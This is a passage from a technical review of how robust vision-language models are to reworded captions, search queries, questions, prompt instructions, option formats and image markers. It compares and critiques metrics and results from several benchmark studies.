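On average, the CLIP, OpenCLIP and EVA02 models put the true caption first about nine times in ten, but the rate varied widely with the kind of change. CLIP ViT-B/16 had a positive rate of 0.955 for objects, 0.827 for colours and 0.665 for numbers.

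The test is fairly easy, because adding "a photo of" changes a caption much less than most people would if they described the picture afresh. Replacing words by rule also produces some odd sentences, such as "A person going down the tracks in a city", where the original had a train. A model might score such a caption lower partly because its wording is unusual, whatever the picture shows.

### Comparing similarity scores across models

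Raw similarity differences can mislead because each model spreads its scores over a different range. Halving all of a model's similarities would halve its invariance error without changing how it ranks captions. Dividing the error by the sensitivity gap removes this effect. The ratio measures how far a harmless rewording moves the score compared with how far a real change of meaning does.

For EVA02-CLIP the ratio is 0.005/0.030, or 0.17, so a paraphrase changes the score about a sixth as much as a wrong word does. For CLIP ViT-B/16 the ratio is 0.008/0.024, or 0.33. EVA02-CLIP is about twice as steady as CLIP by this measure, though the raw errors differ by a factor of 1.6.

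The ratio changes the comparison with OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 more. That model has the same raw error as CLIP ViT-B/16 but nearly twice the gap, so its ratio is 0.17, the same as EVA02-CLIP's. Lee highlights EVA02-CLIP's invariance error as the lowest, but the model has no clear lead when compared by ratio. The published figures have only three decimals, so EVA02-CLIP's ratio could be from about 0.15 to 0.19.

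The ratio is meaningless when the gap is negative and unstable when the gap is close to zero, so it can't be used for the SigLIP models. The positive rate has neither problem and doesn't depend on the range of scores.

### SigLIP's near-chance results

The two SigLIP base models preferred the altered caption slightly more often than the true one. Lee concludes that SigLIP relies more on which words tend to occur together than on what the picture shows.

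This is surprising because SigLIP 2 was the most robust model on unusual images in the audit by Jia and colleagues. Both findings could be right. A dual encoder uses separate networks for images and text, so a model with a good image encoder and a poor text encoder could be robust to unusual scenes but not to changes in wording.

The other explanation is that Lee's software fed text to SigLIP incorrectly. A text encoder reads a caption as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation, every text must be padded with blank tokens to the maximum length of 64, "because that is how the model was trained". Lee used Hugging Face's software for the four SigLIP models and OpenCLIP's for the other five, but the description of the set-up doesn't mention padding.

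Missing padding could plausibly produce both of SigLIP's problems. Without it, the encoder receives short inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its output may depend heavily on their length. Adding "In this image" would change the length and shift the score a lot. Changing "cat" to "person" would keep the length about the same, but the distortion from missing padding could mask the effect of the wrong word.

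Results from other researchers can test whether SigLIP's weakness is real. *SugarCrepe* (2023) offers the most direct comparison because it also pairs each picture with a true caption and a slightly altered one. Its altered captions read naturally, so models can't reject them just for sounding odd. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) ran SigLIP on this benchmark and also tested retrieval, which means finding the matching picture or caption in a large collection. Recall at 5 is the share of searches with a correct match among the first five results. All figures in the table are percentages.

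| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's positive rate | 86.6 | 47.4 | 64.9 |
| SugarCrepe, one word replaced | 80.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| SugarCrepe, two words swapped | 62.5 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| COCO retrieval, recall at 5 | 67.6 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Flickr30K retrieval, recall at 5 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 96.5 |

SigLIP outperforms CLIP in every row except Lee's. On SugarCrepe's object replacements, SigLIP scored the true caption higher 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent in Lee's test of the same kind of change. The benchmarks' different captions could hardly explain a drop from a nearly perfect score to one below chance.

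Lee argues that retrieval scores hide this weakness. They could hide a small weakness, because the wrong captions in a retrieval test usually describe quite different scenes. But SigLIP did well on SugarCrepe, which, like Lee's test, changes only a few words at a time. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, got similar results on SugarCrepe, with 81.3 per cent for SigLIP ViT-B/16, 84.1 for SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 and 80.9 for an EVA-02 model.

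Lee's own examples also suggest an error. SigLIP gave a picture of a cat on a computer a similarity of −0.116 with its true caption. This is strange for such a plain description, because SigLIP's training pushes the similarity of matching pairs up. In the other three examples, of a cat on a bike, a train and a horse, the true caption also scored between −0.079 and −0.096.

The evidence therefore favours a measurement error. Missing padding is the most likely cause, though another mistake in processing the text could have the same effect. Rerunning the four SigLIP models with correct padding would take little compute and probably settle the question. Robustness to image changes and robustness to rewording may still be separate properties, but Lee's SigLIP results are not good evidence that they are.

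### Testing meaning and wording together

SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption, worded differently from the first. The model gets a point only if both true captions score higher than the false one, so it has to distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording. Random guessing succeeds one time in three.

Pham and colleagues found that SigLIP's accuracy on replaced words was 84.1 per cent on SugarCrepe and 73.8 per cent on SugarCrepe++. Much of that difference comes from the lower chance level on SugarCrepe++. After correcting for chance, the scores are 0.68 and 0.61, so the extra wording made the task only a little harder.

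Swapped words are a bigger problem. SigLIP scored 48.0 per cent when the false caption swapped two words of the true one. A multilingual CLIP model in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) scored 89.4 per cent when the false caption replaced an object and 42.6 per cent when it swapped two objects. Dual encoders seem to capture which things a caption mentions better than how those things are related.

Longer captions can also make a detail easier to miss. Delisle and Perona edited one detail in each picture and changed the caption to match, then wrote each pair of captions at three lengths. A short pair might be "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin", while the long versions also describe the sculpture garden around the tin. A model passes only if both correct pairings of picture and caption score higher than both wrong ones.

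Guessing would pass 16.7 per cent of the time, but the best of 22 dual encoders, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9 per cent. Guessing wouldn't necessarily serve users better, because a model that slightly prefers the word "blue" for both of two nearly identical pictures will always fail, even if it detects some difference between them. The SigLIP 2 model's score fell from 14.6 per cent with short captions to 12.4 per cent with long ones, because the changed word made up a smaller part of the text.

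### Reworded search queries

People who search a photo or video collection care about the list of results more than about the similarity scores. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how much that list changes when a user rewords a query. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly video-search evaluation, and used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million still frames from online videos. They then edited the queries in three ways:

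- Lexical edits change the surface of the text, such as its case, spelling or punctuation.
- Syntactic edits reduce the query to keywords or nouns, sometimes in random order.
- Semantic edits paraphrase the query or replace words with synonyms.

Some syntactic edits change meaning. Reducing "a person in front of a blue car" to its nouns removes the colour and the position, so the results should change somewhat.

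To compare two rankings, Tran and Rossetto use rank-biased overlap (RBO). If A_k and B_k are the first k results for the original and edited queries, the standard formula is:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(k−1) · |A_k ∩ B_k| / k

The fraction is the share of the first k results that appear in both lists. The formula averages this share over every depth k, with less weight at greater depths. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The version printed in the paper has an extra division by k, which must be a misprint, because identical lists would then score only about 0.05.

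Instability is 1 − RBO. Tran and Rossetto set p to 0.99, so the weights fall slowly and the first ten depths carry only about 10 per cent of the total weight. A user who looks at only the first few results may therefore see more or less change than the instability score indicates.

### Paraphrases and punctuation

Baseline instability was 0.57. Syntactic and semantic edits had the strongest effects. When a query was paraphrased or its words were replaced with synonyms, the new search results overlapped very little with the original ones. Lexical edits had less effect, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the results.

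Tran and Rossetto then calculated how large each change was relative to the movement of the query's vector. Their brittleness index is:

B = log(instability × average distance between different queries / distance between the original and edited query)

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two text vectors. The index is high when a small change in the text vector causes a large change in the ranking.

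A paraphrase can therefore cause more instability but less brittleness than a full stop. Suppose different queries are 0.5 apart on average. The table uses invented figures and natural logarithms.

| Edit | Distance moved | Instability | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a full stop | 0.005 | 0.2 | ln(0.2 × 0.5 / 0.005) = 3.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.1 | 0.6 | ln(0.6 × 0.5 / 0.1) = 1.1 |

The paraphrase changes the results three times as much but moves the vector twenty times as far. The measured results followed this pattern, with the highest brittleness for trivial edits such as changes to punctuation and case. Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP overreacts to these edits.

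The index itself may produce part of this pattern. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle between two vectors, while the similarity scores that determine the ranking change roughly in proportion to the angle. Halving the angle therefore cuts the distance to a quarter but might only halve the instability, which would double the ratio inside the logarithm. Very small edits would then get a high brittleness score even if the model had no special sensitivity to punctuation changes.

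Instability is the more useful of the two measures for users because it describes how their results change. Brittleness may still reveal problems that are easy to fix. For example, search software can remove a final full stop before passing the query to the model, but it can't easily turn every paraphrase into one standard wording.

### Why another study found synonyms harmless

Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, found nearly the opposite. They applied 13 edits to captions and tested four dual encoders. Synonyms did the least harm overall, and shuffling all the words did the most.

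ALIGN, a dual encoder from Google, scored 116.1 out of a possible 300 on COCO with the original captions, where the score is the sum of recall at 1, 5 and 10. Its score fell to 108.9 with synonyms, 103.1 with typing errors and 85.8 with all the words shuffled. AltCLIP, a multilingual model, followed the same pattern. CLIP's figures are less reliable, since shuffling only the nouns and adjectives in COCO captions apparently lowered its score more than shuffling every word.

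Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the two studies measured. Hendriksen and colleagues checked whether the model still found the one correct picture, while Tran and Rossetto checked whether the whole list of results stayed the same. If a collection has hundreds of pictures of dogs on beaches, changing "beach" to "seashore" in a query could reorder most of them but still leave the correct one near the top.

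The studies also tested word order differently. Hendriksen and colleagues shuffled complete captions, while Tran and Rossetto shuffled only queries they had already reduced to keywords or nouns, where word order matters less.

### The Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric

*PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether paraphrases affect searches for some groups of people more than others. The test used Social Counterfactuals, about 170,000 captioned pictures of people who differ in gender and other attributes. A typical caption is "A photo of a young female academic".

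Their Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric has two parts. With R(q) as the full ranking for query q and R_k(q) as its first k pictures, they are:

global stability = average Spearman correlation between R(q_i) and R(q_j)

local stability = average of |R_k(q_i) ∩ R_k(q_j)| / k

Both averages cover all pairs of paraphrases. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives CLIP's results. Local stability is the percentage of the first 100 pictures that two queries share.

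| Change to the caption | Global stability | Local, all | Local, female | Local, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.030 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| "An image of" to "a picture of" | 0.024 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| "An image of" removed | 0.023 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Synonym for first attribute | 0.021 | 69.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Synonym for second attribute | 0.025 | 73.9 | 78.7 | 75.3 |
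| Synonyms for both | 0.023 | 63.1 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

The local figures, like the other studies, show that changing the frame matters less than changing the words that describe the person. Even so, leaving out "an image of" replaced about a fifth of the first 100 pictures. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the synonyms may differ slightly in meaning.

Schlegel and colleagues interpret the global figures as evidence that small rewordings substantially change the overall ranking, but the figures are hard to believe. The rankings for "an image of" and "a picture of" shared 89 per cent of their first 100 pictures and 92.5 per cent of their first 1,000, so it would be strange if the rest of the two lists were almost unrelated.

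The correlation is also slightly higher for the language model's paraphrases, which shared far fewer pictures. A calculation error could explain this. For example, if the software correlated the pictures' ID numbers in ranked order instead of their ranks, even nearly identical rankings could appear unrelated.

Results were slightly more stable for men with the language model's paraphrases and for women with the attribute synonyms. The largest gap, 3.5 points, appeared when both attributes changed. In captions like the example, the second attribute is the gender word, so the gap may exist only because the synonym for "female" was closer to the original than the one for "male". The study therefore doesn't establish that paraphrasing makes searches less reliable for either group.

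### Training text encoders to handle rewording

The most direct remedy is to train the text encoder further on paraphrases. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) does this with a model called ParaCLIP. In one of its examples, two queries differ only by the word "was". CLIP returned different sets of pictures for them, while ParaCLIP returned the same set for both. ParaCLIP found more of the correct pictures than CLIP for one query but slightly fewer for the other. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

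*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts FARE, the training method against pixel noise, to typing errors. For each caption, the method tries 50 random positions, picks the one where a change moves the text vector furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training then moves the misspelled caption's vector towards the original CLIP's vector for the correct caption.

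This raised CLIP's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5 to 63.3 per cent when each text had the most damaging single-character change. When two characters were changed, retrieval recall averaged about 10 points higher than with ordinary CLIP.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on which changes the training allows. Some one-letter changes produce a different word, such as "cat" to "car", and training a model to ignore them makes it worse at distinguishing meanings. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent. Forbidding changes that produce a different English word avoided most of this loss.

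A model trained this way was among the most stable of the seven that Tran and Rossetto tested. Another stable model used Llama 3, a large language model, as its text encoder. It handled paraphrases better than the others but did poorly on queries cut down to keywords, and its eight-billion-parameter text encoder takes a lot of computing power to run.

Another approach is to train models on false captions, called hard negatives, to make them more sensitive to changes of meaning. This can make them less robust to rewording that keeps the meaning. The table gives percentage results from Pham and colleagues for ordinary CLIP and three models trained with hard negatives.

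| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced words | SugarCrepe++, replaced words | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 69.1 | 55.7 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |

All three beat CLIP on SugarCrepe, and a test of sensitivity alone would rank DAC-LLM first. But CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM fall far behind CLIP on SugarCrepe++, which also requires them to accept a second true caption. They seem to have learned to penalise unfamiliar wording as well as false statements.

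Pham and colleagues fine-tune SigLIP without false captions, matching each picture with its whole caption and with short phrases from it, such as "a red couch". Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures, this raised accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s replaced words from 73.5 to 79.7 per cent and COCO retrieval from 80.3 to 82.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.9 to 73.5. They suggest that the model now gives more weight to the whole scene, which is a disadvantage on ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object.

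## Reworded questions

Models that answer questions don't use CLIP's text encoder, so the results for reworded captions don't apply to them, and researchers have tested them separately. Rewording a question usually lowers their average accuracy only slightly but changes a noticeable share of their answers. Changing the answer instructions or the layout can change which model scores best.

### Questions reworded by people

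*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, a test set with four wordings of each of 40,504 questions from VQA v2, each about a different photograph. People wrote three new wordings of every question. They saw the original and its correct answer, and had to keep the answer the same. Reviewers sent back 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings for another attempt because they were ungrammatical or asked something different.

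Its main measure is the consensus score, CS(k). For each question, it considers every possible set of k wordings and counts the sets in which the model got every wording right:

CS(k) = sets of k wordings answered entirely correctly / all sets of k wordings

If a model gets three of the four wordings right, its score is 3/4 for k = 1, 3/6 for k = 2, 1/4 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. The published figures are averages over all the questions.

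MUTAN, one of the four models tested, was 59.1 per cent accurate on the original questions and 46.9 per cent on the rewordings. Its consensus score fell from 56.7 per cent at k = 1 to 32.8 per cent at k = 4, whereas a perfectly consistent model's score would not fall. This 23.9-point drop implies that about 42 per cent of MUTAN's correct answers were to questions that it got wrong in at least one other wording. The estimate is approximate because MUTAN's four published scores don't quite fit the formula. The loss from each extra wording should never grow, but it rose from 4.7 points between k = 2 and k = 3 to 6.2 points between k = 3 and k = 4.

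Shah and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the model, during training, writes a new question from the picture and its own answer, then answers the new question. The training penalises the model if this second answer differs from the correct answer to the original question. For a model called BUTD, this raised the share of questions answered correctly in all four wordings from 34.5 to 42.6 per cent. Accuracy on the reworded questions rose only from 51.2 to 52.6 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

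These networks are far smaller than current visual question answering models and were trained only on datasets like VQA v2, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Eleven variations of text and image

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested 22 newer models on seven multiple-choice datasets. In six of them, the model receives two pictures side by side and chooses "Left" or "Right" to answer questions such as which animal has longer fur. The seventh, MMBench, has one picture and an average of 3.7 options per question.

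The language model Llama 3 70B reworded the questions. Of the 11 variations, three change the wording but not the meaning, three reverse the meaning, and five change the pictures. When a reversed question has several right answers, the tested model gets credit for any of them, unless its reply also includes the answer to the original question.

The framework records accuracy, consistency and a third measure, certainty, which depends on how many options the model treats as likely. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities to pick a set of likely options, with a cut-off chosen so that the set contains the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. If the question has P options and the set contains C of them:

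certainty = 1 − (C − 1) / (P − 1)

Certainty is 1 if only one option is likely and 0 if all of them are. If two of four options are likely, it is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

### Correcting for chance

Negating a question can make it easier to guess. If only one of a pen, a notebook and a cup is red, "Which object is red?" has one right answer and "Which object is not red?" has two. Random guessing scores about 27 per cent on MMBench's original questions and would score about 73 per cent if every question were negated.

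The chance-corrected score used earlier for image classification deals with this problem. One way to derive it is to suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on the original questions and 75 per cent on their negations. After correction for guessing, its score on the original questions is (0.70 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.59. Its score on the negations is (0.75 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.07, which is hardly better than guessing.

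For scores below chance, Schmalfuss and colleagues divide by c instead of 1 − c, so that a model that is always wrong scores −1. They found the same reversal in their own results on MMBench, where models seemed more accurate on negated questions before the correction but scored higher on the original questions after it. On a dataset with two options, where chance is 50 per cent for both versions, models scored higher on the original questions even without the correction.

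A real model can do better than chance on a question without answering it reliably, so k isn't literally the share of questions it answers reliably. Consistency needs the same correction for chance, because two random answers to a two-option question match half the time.

### A score that combines accuracy and certainty

The framework also combines accuracy and certainty into a reliability score:

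rel = (2·acc − 1)·cert

A model with 80 per cent accuracy and a certainty of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. One with 20 per cent accuracy and a certainty of 0.9 has a reliability of −0.54, meaning it is confidently wrong. A score near 0 can mean either that the model is uncertain or that it is no more accurate than chance.

With two options, the first factor equals chance-corrected accuracy. Neither factor can be greater than 1, so if reliability is 0.3, certainty and corrected accuracy are both at least 0.3.

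For other numbers of options, Schmalfuss and colleagues replace acc with acc^m, choosing m so that chance accuracy becomes 0.5. They state the same guarantee, but it isn't exact with more than two options. If chance is 27 per cent, a model with 70 per cent accuracy and a certainty of 1 has a reliability of 0.66, although its corrected accuracy is 0.59.

### Paraphrases and reversals

The table gives averages over all 22 models, corrected for chance. Accuracy on the original questions was 0.49.

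| Change | Example | Should the answer change? | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "State which animal has longer fur." | No | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Fewer words | "Which fur is longer?" | No | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| More words | "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | No | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Negation | "Which animal has not longer fur?" | Yes | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Antonym | "Which animal has shorter fur?" | Yes | 0.24 | 0.09 |
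| "Less" for "more" | "Which animal has less long fur?" | Yes | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Blur | – | No | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brighter picture | – | No | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Quarter turn | – | No | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Two pictures swapped | – | Yes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Correct picture replaced by a wrong one | – | Yes | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Paraphrases affected individual answers much more than average accuracy. On a test with two options, the drop in corrected accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 for wordier questions would mean that raw accuracy fell from 74.5 to 71 per cent. A consistency of 0.63 would mean that 18.5 per cent of the answers changed. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some answers going from wrong to right.

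Reversals were much harder. On NYU-Depth V2, one of the two-option datasets, consistency for antonyms was −0.34, meaning the models gave the same answer to a question and its opposite about two-thirds of the time. Models showed a similar tendency on NaturalBench, which pairs questions that have opposite answers.

Awkward wording may explain some of the difficulty of the reversed questions. "Which animal has not longer fur?" and "less long fur" are both odd English. But awkwardness can't be the whole explanation, because the antonym version, "Which animal has shorter fur?", is ordinary English, and antonyms had the lowest consistency of any change to the text.

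Swapping the two pictures slightly raised accuracy, although the task was otherwise identical. This suggests that the models tended to favour one side.

### Model family, size and training data

InternVL2 was the most consistent family. Its corrected consistency rose from 0.31 with one billion parameters to 0.71 with 40 billion. Larger models generally did better within a family, but size mattered less across families. InternVL2-2B had nearly the same reliability as LLaVA-1.5 13B (0.17 against 0.18) at about a fifth of the size.

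Schmalfuss and colleagues consider image resolution an unlikely explanation, because the families also differed when only the text changed. They suggest that large amounts of carefully selected training data make models more reliable. The models in the table use language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Training examples | Selection of data | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | Probably over 50 million | Unknown | 0.32 |
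| Cambrian 8B | 9.5 million | Careful | 0.28 |
| CogVLM Chat | 2.25 billion | Loose | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Vicuna) | 1.6 million | Careful | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.2 million | Careful | 0.16 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.4 billion | Loose | 0.06 |

The evidence that careful data selection helps is weak. CogVLM, trained on loosely selected data, did almost as well as Cambrian and clearly better than both LLaVA models. Qwen-VL did badly, but it is a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions. The model families also differ in design, so comparing six models can't isolate the effect of the data.

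All 22 models date from 2023 or 2024, and none is proprietary, because measuring certainty requires access to a model's probabilities. The results therefore can't show how often current models change their answers, but the method can be used to compare tests with different levels of chance.

### Answer instructions

A prompt for a multiple-choice test usually contains a question, a list of options and an instruction about how to answer. Replacing "How many dogs are there?" with "Count the dogs" only rewords the question, whereas replacing "Answer with a letter" with "Think step by step, then give a letter" changes what the model has to do. Users mostly vary the question, while whoever runs the benchmark usually chooses the instruction.

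In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested 61 prompts on ten models and three benchmarks. They changed only the instructions and layout, and kept the questions, options and pictures or videos the same. The simplest prompt told the model to answer directly with the option's letter. Others asked for reasoning, used bad grammar, promised a reward or told the model to play a role. Accuracy differed by up to 15 per cent for certain prompts and models.

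The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, varied more than most of the eight open ones. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to more thorough instruction training, which makes a model follow the prompt more closely. This is plausible, and it means some of the variation is desirable. A prompt telling the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half relative to the simplest prompt. A model that ignored this prompt would look more robust but would be worse at following instructions.

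Other prompts included a misleading hint, such as a 25 per cent chance that option A was correct. The 61 prompts therefore differ in more than wording, so the full range of scores is a poor measure of the effect of paraphrasing. The averages for individual prompts also exclude any open model's score below 80 per cent of its baseline, which makes open models look steadier than they were.

Comparing the simplest prompt with a typical one is more informative. For each model, Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the scores and averages the rest. The table gives results, in percentages, for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

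| Model | Simplest prompt | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5 | 47.8 |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o trails InternVL2.5-38B by 5.8 points and Gemini by 4.8. With a typical prompt, it is level with InternVL2.5-38B and slightly ahead of Gemini. This is probably because the simplest prompt leaves no room for reasoning, and reasoning helped the proprietary models but not the open ones. Both scores are valid, but they measure different abilities, and a ranking based on one prompt doesn't show the difference.

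### Option labels and answer formats

Formatting changes that leave a question's meaning intact can still change how models rank. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) varied only how the answer options were formatted. They combined four kinds of label (such as A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation after or around the label, and three ways of separating the options, for 48 formats. They tested seven models on five datasets and rotated the order of the options, as in MMBench's CircularEval, so order effects can't explain the results.

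Between two of the 48 formats, picked to show the worst case, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first place on one dataset, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points. On two of the datasets, the top model stayed in first place in every format, and on a third the whole ranking was fairly stable.

One cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model never receives "A" as a separate token, although it has to answer with that letter. Several models did worse with formats where this happened. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the label separate, varied least of the seven. This kind of error has little to do with understanding the picture or the question.

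Larger models weren't always steadier. The table shows results on V*Bench, a test that involves finding details in high-resolution pictures, in percentages.

| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

The smaller Qwen model beat the larger one in 7 of the 48 formats, but GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in all 48, even though each model's score varied by 4.2 points. Changing the format can reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it is much less likely to reverse a gap of ten points.

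Users sometimes change the form of the answer they want. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that a model had answered correctly and measured how often the model got a yes-or-no or multiple-choice version wrong. On GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, the rate was above 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V. The test leaves out questions that the model got wrong in open form, so it can't show whether changing the form also produces as many new correct answers as it loses.

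Closely related questions can also have different correct answers, which makes automatic comparison harder. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) gives an example with people on a pavement and cars on a road. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered "no" when asked whether there were more people than cars, but wrongly answered "greater" when asked whether the number of people was greater or less. A program that checked whether the two answers matched would report a mismatch even if the model had correctly answered "no" and "less".

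### Markers drawn on the picture

Some questions are partly drawn on the image. A depth-perception test might mark two points in a photograph with "A" and "B" and ask which is closer to the camera. Changing the colour or size of the markers then rewords the question.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models on questions of this kind, using the popular perception benchmark BLINK and a larger set of their own. Their standard marker was a small red circle with its label above. They also tried 16 other styles, which changed the colour, shape, size or label. Accuracy changed by up to 21 per cent on the same questions, and no style was best for every model.

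They show how a tester could manipulate a ranking by changing the markers or their labels. With the standard marker, InternVL3-8B tied for fourth on BLINK's depth questions, at 76.5 per cent. With a square marker, it came eighth, at 63.5 per cent. With larger label text, it tied for third, at 77.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.5 per cent.

The second result is much weaker than the first. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/85, which suggests the test had 85 questions. If so, InternVL3 lost 11 correct answers with the square marker but gained only one with the larger text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one. A difference of one question is no evidence that either model is better, because a score of around 76 per cent on 85 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

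Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from their larger collection and found that the rankings changed substantially from set to set, even with the same marker. To separate the effect of the marker from the effect of the question set, they compared markers on the same questions. For every model, at least one marker style changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

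That finding is weaker evidence than it seems. With 16 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, a model unaffected by the markers would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one significant result, if the comparisons were independent. The size of some changes is better evidence. On the larger set of matching questions, smaller label text lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and an InternVL model by more than 10 points, and Llama fell from third place to sixth.

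Feng and colleagues saved the pictures at four levels of JPEG compression, with differences that people can hardly see. The order of the models changed considerably on BLINK's depth questions, but only one pair changed places on MME, a more conventional benchmark that mostly tests recognition and knowledge. Feng and colleagues suggest that depth questions depend more on fine visual detail. Small test sets and similar scores probably also contribute to the reordering.

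### Evidence that answers can be stable

Some models handle simple paraphrases fairly well. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested each of three models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They asked about the colour in eight ways, including "What color is the banana?", "Identify the color of the banana" and a polite request beginning "Can you tell me".

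The model gave the same answer to a reworded question as to the original 93.9 per cent of the time, and it gave the same answer to all eight wordings for 81.7 per cent of the pictures. If changes of answer had been independent and equally likely on every picture, only about 64 per cent of the pictures would have had the same answer for all eight wordings. The changes were evidently concentrated on certain pictures, probably those where the model was already uncertain.

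This test is fairly easy because the question is short and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared only two answers, the colour shown and the object's usual colour. They checked which one the model rated higher instead of reading its full reply. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, 93.9 per cent corresponds to a corrected consistency of 0.88. That is higher than the 0.78 for questions turned into instructions in the 22-model test, but not by enough to contradict that result.

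Among the larger models, Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with its original answers 93 per cent of the time, but InternVL2-26B only 80 per cent. InternVL2-26B favoured the colour in the picture in only 55 to 57 per cent of cases when the wording was "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76 per cent for the other wordings. A model family with a good average can therefore still be unstable on some kinds of question.

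Agreement was also low, at 48 to 54 per cent, when the researchers reversed the question and asked which of two objects was smaller instead of which was bigger. This is close to chance, and they suspect that the models were matching keywords rather than comparing sizes.

Models trained for a particular task can lose accuracy when questions are reworded. In *Geo3DVQA*, Tsujimoto, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about building heights, land use and visible sky in aerial photographs, which raised its accuracy from 26.4 to 48.7 per cent. When GPT-4 paraphrased all the test questions, accuracy fell to 39.7 per cent. This was still higher than the model's score before training and the 33.8 per cent scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model not trained for the task.

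When the questions were paraphrased, the trained model's lead over the untrained version shrank from 22.3 points to 13.3, so most of the improvement remained. The untrained models' scores are for the original wording, so the real lead could be larger if paraphrasing also lowered those models' scores. Some of the drop could come from faulty paraphrases, because the researchers checked only 1 per cent of them for a change in meaning.

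The training questions came from fixed templates, so the model may have learned their wording along with the task. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained small Qwen models on exam questions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Models trained with a single prompt template became less accurate on familiar kinds of questions as the test used more unseen templates, up to 15. Accuracy stayed about the same for models trained with several templates.

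### Tests of models from 2026

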